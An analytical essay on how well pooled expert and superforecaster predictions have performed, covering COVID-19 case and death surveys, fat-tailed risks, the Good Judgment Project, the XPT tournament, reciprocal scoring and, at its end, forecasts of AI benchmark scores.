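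A linear pool can be too narrow. If all the experts center their forecasts on the same wrong number, the pool is only as wide as their individual ranges. Economists' forecasts barely differed before 2008, so a linear pool of them would have been wide only if each economist had allowed for a common shock. A linear pool also assigns zero probability to any outcome that every expert considers impossible.

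That last problem can arise from the way an analyst turns answers into distributions. In the first eight surveys, the experts forecast case numbers by naming the smallest, most likely and largest possible values. McAndrew and Reich turned each answer into a triangle that peaks at the most likely value m and falls to zero at the smallest value s and the largest value l. The chance of exceeding a value x above the peak is then

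(l − x)² / ((l − s)(l − m))

An expert who names 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 therefore gives a 20% chance of more than 50,000 cases and no chance of more than 80,000.

### The weekly forecasts

Each Monday or Tuesday, the experts forecast how many confirmed cases the United States would have by Sunday. In the first four surveys, the pool's median was on average 51% too low. When an outbreak is growing fast, an error that large means the forecast is a few days behind. In late March the count quadrupled in a week, so it had been half as high about three and a half days earlier.

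The remaining nine medians were on average 2.5% away from the outcome, but overestimates and underestimates cancel in this average, so a typical forecast could have been further off. One of the nine was at least 28% too low.

Even so, all thirteen of the pool's 90% ranges contained the reported number of cases, including the four from the weeks when the median was far too low. If the outcomes were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges would contain all thirteen about 25% of the time, so the result is compatible with good calibration. McAndrew and Reich suggest that the ranges may have been somewhat too wide.

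They compared the experts with an "unskilled forecaster" who treats every value between the lowest and highest that any expert named as equally likely. In forecasting cases, the median expert did worse than this baseline in each of the first five surveys and better in seven of the last eight. The early forecasts were too low and too narrow, while the baseline gave some probability to every value up to the most pessimistic expert's limit. The baseline is fairly demanding for one meant to represent ignorance, since someone who knew nothing about epidemics wouldn't know what the most pessimistic expert thought.

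The linear pool ranked in the top half on 36 of 44 questions, and its average ranking was higher than that of any expert who completed at least ten surveys, although it was rarely the best forecast on a question. The scoring rule depends on the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome, so it heavily penalizes narrow ranges that miss. This favors the linear pool, which is rarely narrow. Giving more weight to experts with better records did not significantly improve the pool, because experts who did well on one survey often did badly on another.

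The surveys also asked five times, between 16 March and 4 May, how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of 2020. The pool's medians were between 150,000 and just over 250,000. The COVID Tracking Project counted 336,802 deaths, so every median was too low, but the pool's range included the outcome every time. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the pool put the chance of more than 250,000 deaths at 46%. A computer model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000.

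These ranges were very wide. In the first survey on deaths, the 90% range started at 6,000, fewer than in a mild flu season. A hospital planner could have done little with a range like that, but would at least have known that hundreds of thousands of deaths were a serious possibility.

The wording of the question may have biased the experts' answers. According to McAndrew's slides, it began with the statement that flu had killed between 11,000 and 95,000 Americans a year over the previous nine seasons. Everyone who answered saw the same comparison, so if it lowered their estimates, averaging would not have removed the effect.

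The experts were much further off about the total number of infections, which nobody could observe directly. Their median estimates implied that tests had detected between 6% and 16% of infections. Most models fitted a year later put the total far higher, by a factor of 100 to 1,000 for early March. Models available in March 2020 had agreed with the experts, but perhaps because the experts relied on them, so the agreement was weak evidence that either was right.

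### A forecast for 29 March

In the survey of 16 and 17 March, 18 experts also forecast the number of confirmed cases on 29 March. Their average guess was about 20,000. UnHerd gave the actual number as 122,653, about six times the average guess. The survey's organisers later recorded 139,061, about seven times the average guess.

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter also discuss the result in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19*. The pool's 80% range for 29 March was 10,500 to 81,500, and the count was higher than 15 of the 18 experts had considered possible. At most three of the individual ranges, or 17%, contained the outcome. Nearly all of them should have, because the experts had meant them to run from the smallest to the largest possible value.

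In the same survey, the pool's 80% range for 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180, and the count was 33,404. The thirteen weekly ranges that all contained the outcome were 90% ranges, which end at the 95th percentile instead of the 90th. If the organisers calculated both kinds of range in the same way, the count fell between the pool's 90th and 95th percentiles.

The count was 38% above the top of the 80% range on 22 March and 71% above it a week later. Cases multiply in an epidemic, so a small error in the growth rate compounds every day. So if forecasters have been well calibrated for the following Sunday, that is weak evidence that they will be well calibrated for the Sunday after that.

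Some of the error came from a jump in testing. The political blog Hot Air (2020) reported that American laboratories were doing 10,000 to 15,000 tests a day when the experts answered, and 100,000 a day by 29 March. The experts may have assumed that testing would stay slow, which would have kept confirmed cases low however fast the virus spread.

A rough calculation shows how much the growth in testing could have raised the number of new cases. At 12,500 tests a day, laboratories would have done 150,000 tests in 12 days. If testing instead climbed steadily to 100,000 a day, they did about 675,000, or 4.5 times as many. If the experts expected no increase in testing, and the extra tests were as likely to be positive as the earlier ones, testing alone would have made new cases 4.5 times as high as expected. They were actually six or seven times as high. But the experts probably expected some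 increase, and wider testing may have reached people who were less likely to be infected, so the true contribution of testing could be much smaller.

Testing can't be the whole explanation, because the experts had also badly underestimated how many people were already infected. They shared both errors, since nobody on the panel could see the hidden infections and the growth in laboratory capacity affected the accuracy of every forecast.

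A week later, with more data and only six days to go, the experts' central forecast for 29 March was 117,000, about 16% below the count of 139,000.

One forecaster who did better gave much wider ranges. UnHerd describes a forecast by Tom Liptay, a superforecaster (someone chosen for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). On 25 March, when the United States had just recorded its 1,000th death, Liptay gave an 80% chance that the total on 13 April would be between 3,000 and 50,000, with a best estimate of 12,000. The actual total was 22,108, nearly twice the best estimate but within the range. Liptay and a colleague had by then answered only three of the survey's questions, and Liptay called the results mostly statistical noise.

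### British experts and the public

Recchia and colleagues ran their own survey in April 2020, mostly between the 7th and 12th. They asked 140 British experts, including statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, and 2,086 members of the public to predict four figures for the end of the year. For each figure, they gave a best estimate and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

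For deaths in the UK, the experts' median forecast was 30,000. The median was 20,000 among all the laypeople and 25,000 among the quarter who scored best on a numeracy test. The official count was 75,346.

| Group | Median forecast of UK deaths | Share of 75% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30,000 | 36% |
| Laypeople with high numeracy | 25,000 | 16% |
| All laypeople | 20,000 | 10% |

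On average, 1.8 of each expert's four ranges contained the outcome, when three should have. Experts were still clearly better calibrated than the public, who averaged about 0.5. The experts had volunteered through social media and probably answered quickly, so the survey doesn't show how well government advisers would have done.

The other questions help explain the forecasts of deaths, because deaths equal infections multiplied by the share of infected people who die. The laypeople's median forecast was 250,000 infections, about 25 times lower than the later estimate of 6.4 million. Their median fatality rate was 40 deaths per 1,000 infections, more than three times the estimate of 11.8, so the two errors partly offset each other. The experts' medians of 4 million infections and 9.5 deaths per 1,000 were much closer, but both were too low, so their errors reinforced each other. Recchia and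 colleagues calculated the 6.4 million figure by dividing deaths by an estimated fatality rate, so it is only as accurate as that rate.

They also built linear pools from the ranges, spreading 75% of each person's probability evenly over the stated range and the other 25% over strips on either side, each up to half as wide as the range. For an expert whose range was 10,000 to 50,000 deaths, this put some probability on numbers up to 70,000 and none on the actual toll of 75,346.

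The linear pool of the experts' ranges still scored much better than their median did. Recchia and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole distribution with the outcome; lower scores are better. For a single-number forecast, the score is its distance from the truth. The expert pool scored 24,301, while a single-number forecast of 30,000 deaths would have scored 45,346. Keeping the width of the ranges removed almost half of the penalty, even though the pool was centred far too low. If the outcome had been 30,000, the single-number forecast would have scored zero and the pool would have scored worse.

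Both the American and the British experts were too optimistic about COVID-19, but correcting the next epidemic forecast upwards may not improve it. Recchia and colleagues cite research that found only 37% of published predictions of deaths in the 2014 Ebola outbreak were between half and one and a half times the true number. Of seven best-case predictions, four were still higher than the actual toll. A reader who had learned from Ebola to adjust forecasts downwards would have made the COVID-19 forecasts worse. Forecasters may all guess too high in one outbreak and too low in the next, and a wider range allows for both errors.

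Governments also wanted to know what would happen if they changed their policies. McAndrew and Reich asked the American experts for two forecasts of daily cases in each of three states, one assuming that the state would relax its restrictions further and one assuming that it wouldn't. They later judged which scenario was closer to each state's actual policy, and in all three states the 80% range for that scenario contained the outcome. For Georgia, the median forecast was 1,044 cases a day if the state loosened restrictions and 487 if it didn't. The actual figure was about 595. McAndrew and Reich chose the second scenario because Georgia had extended its stay-at-home order for vulnerable people, and they reported an error of 18%. But Georgia was also letting businesses reopen, and the error under the first scenario would have been 75%. Scoring a conditional forecast requires someone to decide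 afterwards which condition was met, and this decision can change the score a great deal.

### What superforecasters said about 200,000 cases

The best-known COVID-19 forecast by superforecasters has been described as both a failure and a success. It concerned how many cases the World Health Organization (WHO) would have reported worldwide by 20 March 2020. The Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid* presents it as a humbling failure, because on 20 February a group of superforecasters gave only a 3% chance to more than 200,000 cases and saw no reason to change this two weeks later. Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* also gives the 3% figure. But the Time magazine article *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (Law, 2020) lists the forecast as a success. It says that the team predicted in early February that there would be 100,000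 to 200,000 cases, and that the world reached 200,000 one day before the deadline.

The accounts are compatible. The superforecasters gave probabilities for ranges of possible answers. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), published by a consultancy that worked with the superforecasters' company, reports that on 13 March they put 86% on 100,000 to 200,000, down from a peak of 96% in early March, and 13% on more than 200,000. The 96% peak left at most 4% for all the other ranges, which fits the reported 3%.

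Law's article gives the forecast too much credit, because the range rated most likely was wrong. On the yes-or-no question of whether there would be more than 200,000 cases, a 3% forecast has a Brier score of 0.94 and a 13% forecast has a score of 0.76. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The forecast was still far closer to the actual number of cases than the American experts' forecast for 29 March. The count was only slightly above the favoured range, but yes-or-no scoring treats 199,000 and 201,000 cases as opposite outcomes.

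By 13 March, extending a simple trend gave a better forecast than the superforecasters did. The WHO had reported 125,288 cases on 12 March, about 7,000 more than the day before. Eurasia Group calculated that the total would reach around 190,000 by 20 March at that rate and warned that faster growth could easily push it over 200,000. Steady growth of about 5.9% a day, the latest percentage increase, would have given about 198,000. Someone who only extended the trend would have put the chance of crossing 200,000 somewhere near 50%, compared with the superforecasters' 13%. One question can't show who was generally more accurate.

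A different group answered the same question on a public website that anyone could join. Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020) records 3,268 forecasts by 831 people. The crowd's final forecast was 100% for more than 200,000 cases, but the WHO had already reported more than 200,000 on 19 March, before the question closed. The final forecast therefore doesn't show what the public crowd thought in February, when the superforecasters said 3%.

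### Quantities with fat tails

Epidemic deaths are hard to average because a few enormous outbreaks can account for most of the total. Statisticians call such quantities fat-tailed. Adding one pandemic to a list of 1,000 outbreaks can multiply the average number of deaths, whereas adding the tallest person in the world to a group of 1,000 people hardly changes their average height.

Suppose that every outbreak on a list kills at least 1,000 people, and that the chance of an outbreak exceeding a given death toll is inversely proportional to that toll. One outbreak in ten then kills more than 10,000 people, one in a hundred kills more than 100,000, and so on. Outbreaks that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people contribute about 2,300 deaths to the average. Those that kill between 10,000 and 100,000 are a tenth as common but ten times as deadly, so they also contribute about 2,300, as does each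 further tenfold range. Without an upper limit on deaths, the average is therefore infinite. It is about 9,200 if no outbreak can kill more than 10 million people, and about 16,000 if the limit is the world's population.

A record of past outbreaks will usually understate this average. Under the same assumptions, a list of 100 outbreaks has about a 90% chance of containing none that killed more than a million people. If it contains none, its average leaves out more than half of the expected deaths, even though 100 cases may seem like enough for a reliable base rate.

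Likewise, averaging forecasts doesn't help at all if the forecasters' errors are fat-tailed enough. The average of a million independent draws from a Cauchy distribution, a textbook example of an extremely fat-tailed curve, is exactly as variable as a single draw. The earlier formula for the error of an average doesn't apply here because it assumes that each forecaster's error has a finite variance, which the Cauchy distribution lacks. Cooke's panels came close to this in practice, when a few experts' wild answers ruined the average of the medians.

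Suppose 17 experts forecast 200,000 deaths from a new disease and one forecasts 2 million. The mean is 300,000. If the last expert says 20 million instead, the mean jumps to 1.3 million, so one person largely determines it. The median is 200,000 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the lone expert's warning. A linear pool handles the disagreement better, because it keeps that expert's opinion as a 1 in 18 chance of a much larger disaster. But the expected number of deaths under the linear pool is the same unstable mean, because a pool's mean is always the average of its members' means.

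### Whether to forecast pandemics at all

Three groups of researchers argued in the International Journal of Forecasting about what these problems mean for epidemic forecasts. In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner collected predictions that were badly wrong. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. Ioannidis and his colleagues blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and selective reporting, among other things. They expected epidemic forecasting to continue, and asked modellers to publish whole distributions, check them continually against results, and consider the harm done by lockdowns as well as by the virus.

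Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo replied in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables* (2020) that the failure of such predictions should surprise nobody. A single number gives very little information about a fat-tailed quantity, so a wrong forecast is a bad reason to relax precautions. Cirillo and Taleb had studied 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years and found the death tolls so fat-tailed that their mean appeared infinite before accounting for the limited number of people alive. On this view, governments should consider how bad the outcome could be and act early against threats that multiply, even when there is little evidence.

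Their criticism extends to forecasting tournaments, which mostly score yes-or-no questions. If the question is whether the WHO will report more than 200,000 cases, a forecast gets the same score whether the total is 201,000 or 20 million, though 20 million cases would do far more damage. A forecaster can have an excellent record on such questions and still say little about the rare outcomes that do most of the harm.

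Some commentators on the superforecasters' 3% forecast reached a similar practical conclusion while still using probabilities. Slate Star Codex argued that predicting the pandemic in February was hard, and that the real failure was treating a small chance of disaster as no chance. UnHerd made the same argument by multiplying likelihood by impact. If early preparation costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage in a pandemic, it is worth paying for at any probability above 2%, so even the 3% forecast, which scored badly, would have justified it.

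This calculation needs a rough probability, a point Philip Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers pressed against Taleb and colleagues in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022). Tetlock co-founded the project that first identified superforecasters. They wrote that the project was meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments, which required questions with quick answers, and that it had never claimed to measure the size of extreme disasters. They saw the two approaches as complementary. Tournament forecasters try to detect real events without raising many false alarms, while Taleb and colleagues accept many false alarms to avoid missing a catastrophe.

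Responding to false alarms uses up resources, however, and governments can't prepare fully for every imaginable disaster. Tetlock and colleagues asked how anyone could justify accepting false alarms for one threat and not another without at least tacitly judging how likely each is. They also conceded that it is unclear how much the methods that improve forecasts of ordinary events, such as training and teamwork, can improve probability estimates for rare events with enormous consequences.

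## Testing whether a good track record carries over to new kinds of question

Superforecasters earned their title in the Good Judgment Project, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers answered hundreds of questions, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011, and the best of them built an impressive record. Whether that record is a reason to trust them about an unprecedented event depends on what made them accurate and how much the tournament's questions resembled such events.

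The researchers assigned volunteers at random to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them a tutorial on probability, with advice to look for reference classes, average predictions from different sources and avoid overconfidence. Volunteers could update their forecasts whenever they liked, and the researchers measured their accuracy with Brier scores. Each year, the top 2% became superforecasters and could work together in elite teams the following year.

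*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) compared the groups' forecasts from 30 days before each outcome was known. It used yes-or-no questions that had been open for no more than 180 days, with "yes" always meaning a change from the status quo. On 191 questions, the average Brier scores were 0.21 for untrained individuals, 0.19 for trained individuals and 0.14 for trained teams. On 140 questions, superforecasters scored 0.08, while trained teams again scored 0.14.

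The researchers estimated that the status quo changed on about 19% of the questions. Someone who always gave a 0% chance of change would therefore have scored about 0.19, roughly as well as the people working alone. Someone who knew the base rate in advance and always said 19% would have scored about 0.15. The teams narrowly beat 0.15, and the superforecasters beat it easily.

### Bias, information and noise

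Satopää and colleagues wanted to know why some groups did better, so they built a model that splits forecasting error into three parts. They explain it with a game in which a researcher flips a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the results of two fair coin flips should always give a 25% chance that both are heads, which gives an average Brier score of 0.19. A second forecaster has partial information because she sees the first flip. She says 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and scores 0.125. A third sees an unrelated coin, mistakes it for the first flip, and also says 0% or 50%. His answers vary just as much, but the variation is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome, and he scores 0.25. A fourth sees no flips and has a bias, wrongly believing that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. He says 36% and scores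 0.20.

The noisy forecaster does worse than the one who knows nothing. Removing the noise improves the score from 0.25 to 0.19, but only information about the flips can lower it further.

Noise in the model includes some shared error. If a thousand forecasters all base their answers on the same unrelated coin flip, those answers count as noise because they have nothing to do with the outcome, but averaging them doesn't help.

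For real events, the model uses the pool of evidence from the partial information framework, in which an event happens if the evidence adds up to a positive total. Each forecaster has an impression of that total. Bias is the average gap between impression and total. Information is the covariance between them, from 0 for none to 1 for omniscience. Noise is the remaining variance in the impressions. Untrained individuals had an information level of 0.32 and a noise level of 1.02, compared with 0.60 and 0.28 for superforecasters.

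About half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals came from lower noise, about a third from lower bias, and about a sixth from more information, even though they had almost twice as much information. The tutorial was meant to reduce biases but improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues suspect that it helped people turn vague hunches such as "very likely" into consistent numbers.

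Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and extracted more information from the group.

I expect low noise to carry over to new kinds of question better than information does. Someone who uses probabilities consistently about elections will probably do so about a new technology, though knowing a lot about elections won't help. But without relevant information, even a perfectly consistent forecaster can only use a base rate, so the forecast is only as good as that rate.

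### Questions without a base rate

The Good Judgment Project's questions covered subjects as varied as the gap between German and Spanish bond yields, Arctic sea ice, Ebola, the Syrian civil war and the building of islands in the South China Sea. Bond yields and sea ice have long records. For other questions, forecasters could count past United Nations arms embargoes or look up how much the euro usually moves against the dollar. The Syrian war and the island building had no close precedents, or at least none that everyone would have agreed on.

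Even on those questions, forecasters could use the fact that most things don't change within six months. Satopää and colleagues treat "changes to the status quo" as the reference class for the whole set. That class is a reasonable starting point for a question about the next few months, but it helps little in judging whether something will happen within 50 years.

The published scores are averages over all the questions, so they can hide poor results on a few strange ones. Suppose that 10 of the superforecasters' 140 questions had no useful base rate. If they scored 0.07 on the other 130 and 0.21 on those 10, their average would still be 0.08. A score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 50% baseline.

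Tournaments also give people little reason to be careful about small probabilities. If an event has a 5% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 5% has an expected Brier score of 0.0475, and one who says 0.5% has an expected score of 0.0495. Understating the risk tenfold makes the expected score only about 4% worse and improves the actual score 19 times out of 20, so the gamble may make sense for someone who mainly wants to finish first. Satopää and colleagues suspect that this explains why superforecasters briefly became more biased than ordinary teams in the last days before some questions closed, underestimating the chance of change.

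### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A later tournament tested superforecasters on subjects with fewer precedents. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some of which concerned the year 2100. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known.

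According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these questions. Educated members of the public did much worse, typically scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like being at the 3rd percentile.

The pooled forecast, which was the median of the participants' forecasts, was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual participant. If accuracy followed a bell curve, an improvement of that size would move a typical participant from the 50th to about the 84th percentile. But a rule that extended current trends did at least as well, and there was only weak evidence that the pooled forecast beat a rule that predicted no change. Individual participants beat neither rule.

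The Institute points out that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Insight adds little on such questions. The rules would have done worse on a list with more surprises, and most of the surprises among the 38 questions were about AI.

Four of the questions were about how soon AI systems would reach certain levels of performance. Three used standard tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. The fourth was about winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

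| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Averaging the superforecasters' 2.3% with the experts' 8.6% would not have made the olympiad forecast accurate, since any weighted average falls between the two. Scored as a yes-or-no question, those forecasts get Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84 respectively.

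Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, about 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

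In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. As with Ebola and COVID-19, a correction based on the errors in one field would have made the forecasts in the other worse. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out over a mixed set of questions, so a group's average bias looks small even though its forecasts in each field are badly biased.

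### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

XPT participants also estimated the risk of catastrophes by 2100, and disagreed widely. The Institute hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose estimates to trust. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views on long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

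Part of the reason may be that 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. Suppose the true correlation between skill and beliefs about risk is 0.3, but scores on these 38 questions would correlate at only 0.25 with scores on another 38 like them. The expected correlation between scores and beliefs is then 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. Even if all 169 participants had answered every question, a correlation of that size would come out statistically significant only about half the time.

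Mixing questions on different topics could also hide a connection between accuracy and worry about AI. Someone who expects technology to advance quickly would have gained points on AI and lost them on climate technology. If such people also worry more about AI, their overall accuracy would not show whether their worry is justified.

A deeper reason is that the 38 questions tested different beliefs from the ones behind the long-run estimates. Two people can agree about next year's AI test scores and disagree about whether a much more capable AI would be dangerous. Similarly, forecasters could build excellent records in the calm years before the 2008 crisis without showing whether they understood mortgage risk.

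The result means that the short-run record gives no good reason to prefer the gloomier or the more optimistic participants. One side's estimates could still be better founded, for reasons that the questions never tested. Accuracy over five to eight years could also be more informative, and the Institute plans to check this when the next questions resolve in 2030. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

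### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Researchers could instead check forecasts made decades ago, but these are often too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow by 55% from 1975 to reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so whether the forecast was right depends on how close it had to be.

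Tetlock had collected some forecasts that were easier to score. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. Once the 25 years were up, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024).

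On nuclear weapons, experts on the subject had an average Brier score of 0.034 (lower is better), and the other participants 0.057. Always forecasting the average frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance, would have scored about 0.08. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise made no difference. Both groups did better than the 0.13 they would have scored by always forecasting the average frequency. Accuracy declined about 2.5 times faster with time on the border questions than on the nuclear ones.

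This shows that some people have some ability to forecast 25 years ahead on some subjects, but the evidence is thin. The only new nuclear powers in the study were India, Pakistan and North Korea, and Pakistan tested within weeks of India in 1998. The 1988 expert group had four members. Participants spent about a minute on each country, and Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

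Pooling helped most at the longest range. For forecasts 5 and 10 years ahead, the best method assumed that forecasters held different information and tried to combine it. At 25 years, a simple average did slightly better. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialised knowledge still mattered over 5 or 10 years, while most of the disagreement about the more distant future was noise.

The answer form introduced another shared error. Participants could choose only multiples of 10%, and the researchers told them to round down to zero if a probability was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. If everyone on a panel thinks an event has a 3% chance and rounds it to zero, the pooled forecast is zero, however large the panel.

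The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945.

| Years ahead | Proliferation experts | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

No such attack happened by 2022, so the experts scored better. But when an event does not happen, whoever gave it the lowest probability scores best. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if there had been a nuclear war by 2007, the experts would have had a worse Brier score than the others, 0.85 against 0.73.

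Twenty-five years without nuclear war are very weak evidence for the experts. The chance of no nuclear war in that time was 89% if they were right and 82% if the other group was. A reader who started out thinking the two groups were equally likely to be right should now put the probability that the experts are right at 0.89 / (0.89 + 0.82), or 52%.

Consistency gives a better reason to prefer the experts' figures, and a reader could have checked it in 1997. If the risk is 5% per decade and stays the same, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, which matches the experts' figure. The other participants' 13% per decade would add up to 75% over a century, far above the 42% they gave. They may have expected the danger to fall over time, but people often underestimate how quickly risks accumulate. The experts' figures could still be wrong if the 5% is wrong.

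Because catastrophes matter so much, Tetlock and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of them with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. If the true chance is 5%, a forecast of 0.5% makes the expected logarithmic score about 36% worse, compared with 4% for the Brier score.

### Paying forecasters when no outcome will arrive

Scoring rules of either kind need an outcome, and for some questions the outcome comes too late or never. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a manager who wants to know the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If the forecaster gets paid after the quarter ends, the best strategy is to say zero, because a bankrupt firm won't pay anyone. Someone forecasting a global catastrophe has the same incentive to say zero.

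Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which an organiser splits people with strong records into two teams that can't communicate. The closer a forecaster's answer is to the other team's median, the larger the prize. If each forecaster expects the other team to research the question carefully and answer honestly, the best way to match them is to do the same.

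The method can go wrong if people expect little effort from one another. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If the others know that Anna always does the serious work, and believe that such work leads everyone to the same answer, then doing it is the only strategy that wins the prize.

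Karger and colleagues tested the method by asking 1,284 people, recruited online, to forecast ten quantities about three and a half weeks ahead, such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, and another for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The first two groups were almost equally accurate, with median scores of −0.53 and −0.52 on a scale where lower is better. Both did clearly better than the control group, which had a median score of −0.34. On a second measure, which used the forecasters' whole ranges, the group paid for closeness to the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy.

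This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. But Lehmann notes that the experiment did not have two groups predicting each other, which is the core of the idea. Participants may have assumed that superforecasters would be close to the truth, so predicting their forecasts felt much like predicting the outcome. The questions were also about familiar quantities with plenty of recent data, and all of them had outcomes.

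A second study came closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent. Without communicating, the teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Karger and colleagues see this agreement as a sign that the method gives stable results.

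The forecasters also predicted the total number of deaths without any new policy, which could be compared with the actual outcome. Their forecasts were much too low. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but the United States had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. The scoring rewarded them for agreeing with one another.

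The scoring rule could not have corrected this. Suppose a member of one team expected 380,000 deaths in 2020 but thought the other team would settle on about 280,000. Entering 380,000 would have cost that person prize money, although it was almost exactly right. Lehmann makes the same point about simpler schemes that reward agreement. Someone who recognises the animal in a photograph as an Iberian lynx would do better to write "lynx", because other people probably won't know the species.

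Karger and colleagues give two answers to this objection. First, a large team will probably find a useful fact even if it is obscure. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering it, the chance that nobody does is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This assumes that whoever finds it can convince enough teammates to move the median. Second, forecasters with excellent records are unlikely to be biased, so nobody gains by expecting them to be. For an unprecedented event, this answer assumes that a good record carries over to new kinds of question.

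Most forecasters seem to have been honest. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said their answers had differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. But honest forecasters can still share a mistaken assumption. If both teams believe that an event has a 2% chance, they get top marks whether the real chance is 1% or 30%.

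Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that such scores are a "silver standard" and should be treated with caution. They suggest asking forecasters to predict both the outcome of every long-run event and what the other team will say about it. As in Rilling's method, a gap between the two answers would point to private evidence, but a mistake that everyone shares would usually leave no gap.

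## Judging pooled forecasts of new AI capabilities

Since 2021, several groups have asked crowds to forecast what AI systems would be able to do a year or two later, and many of the outcomes are now known.

Some questions ask for the next value in a measured series, such as the best score on a particular test at the end of the year. Forecasters can see the earlier scores and how fast they have risen. Other questions ask when AI will first show an ability that nobody has measured, such as solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Forecasters then have theories, analogies and the statements of AI companies, but no earlier scores. If pooling needs relevant knowledge, pooled forecasts should do well on measured series and badly on first appearances. Forecasts of first appearances have been poor, but forecasts of measured series have been excellent in one survey and far off in others.

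### Test scores in 2025

The website AI Digest asked people to forecast how AI would progress in 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. Five questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score when forecasters answered | Pooled forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
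|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | very hard maths problems | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
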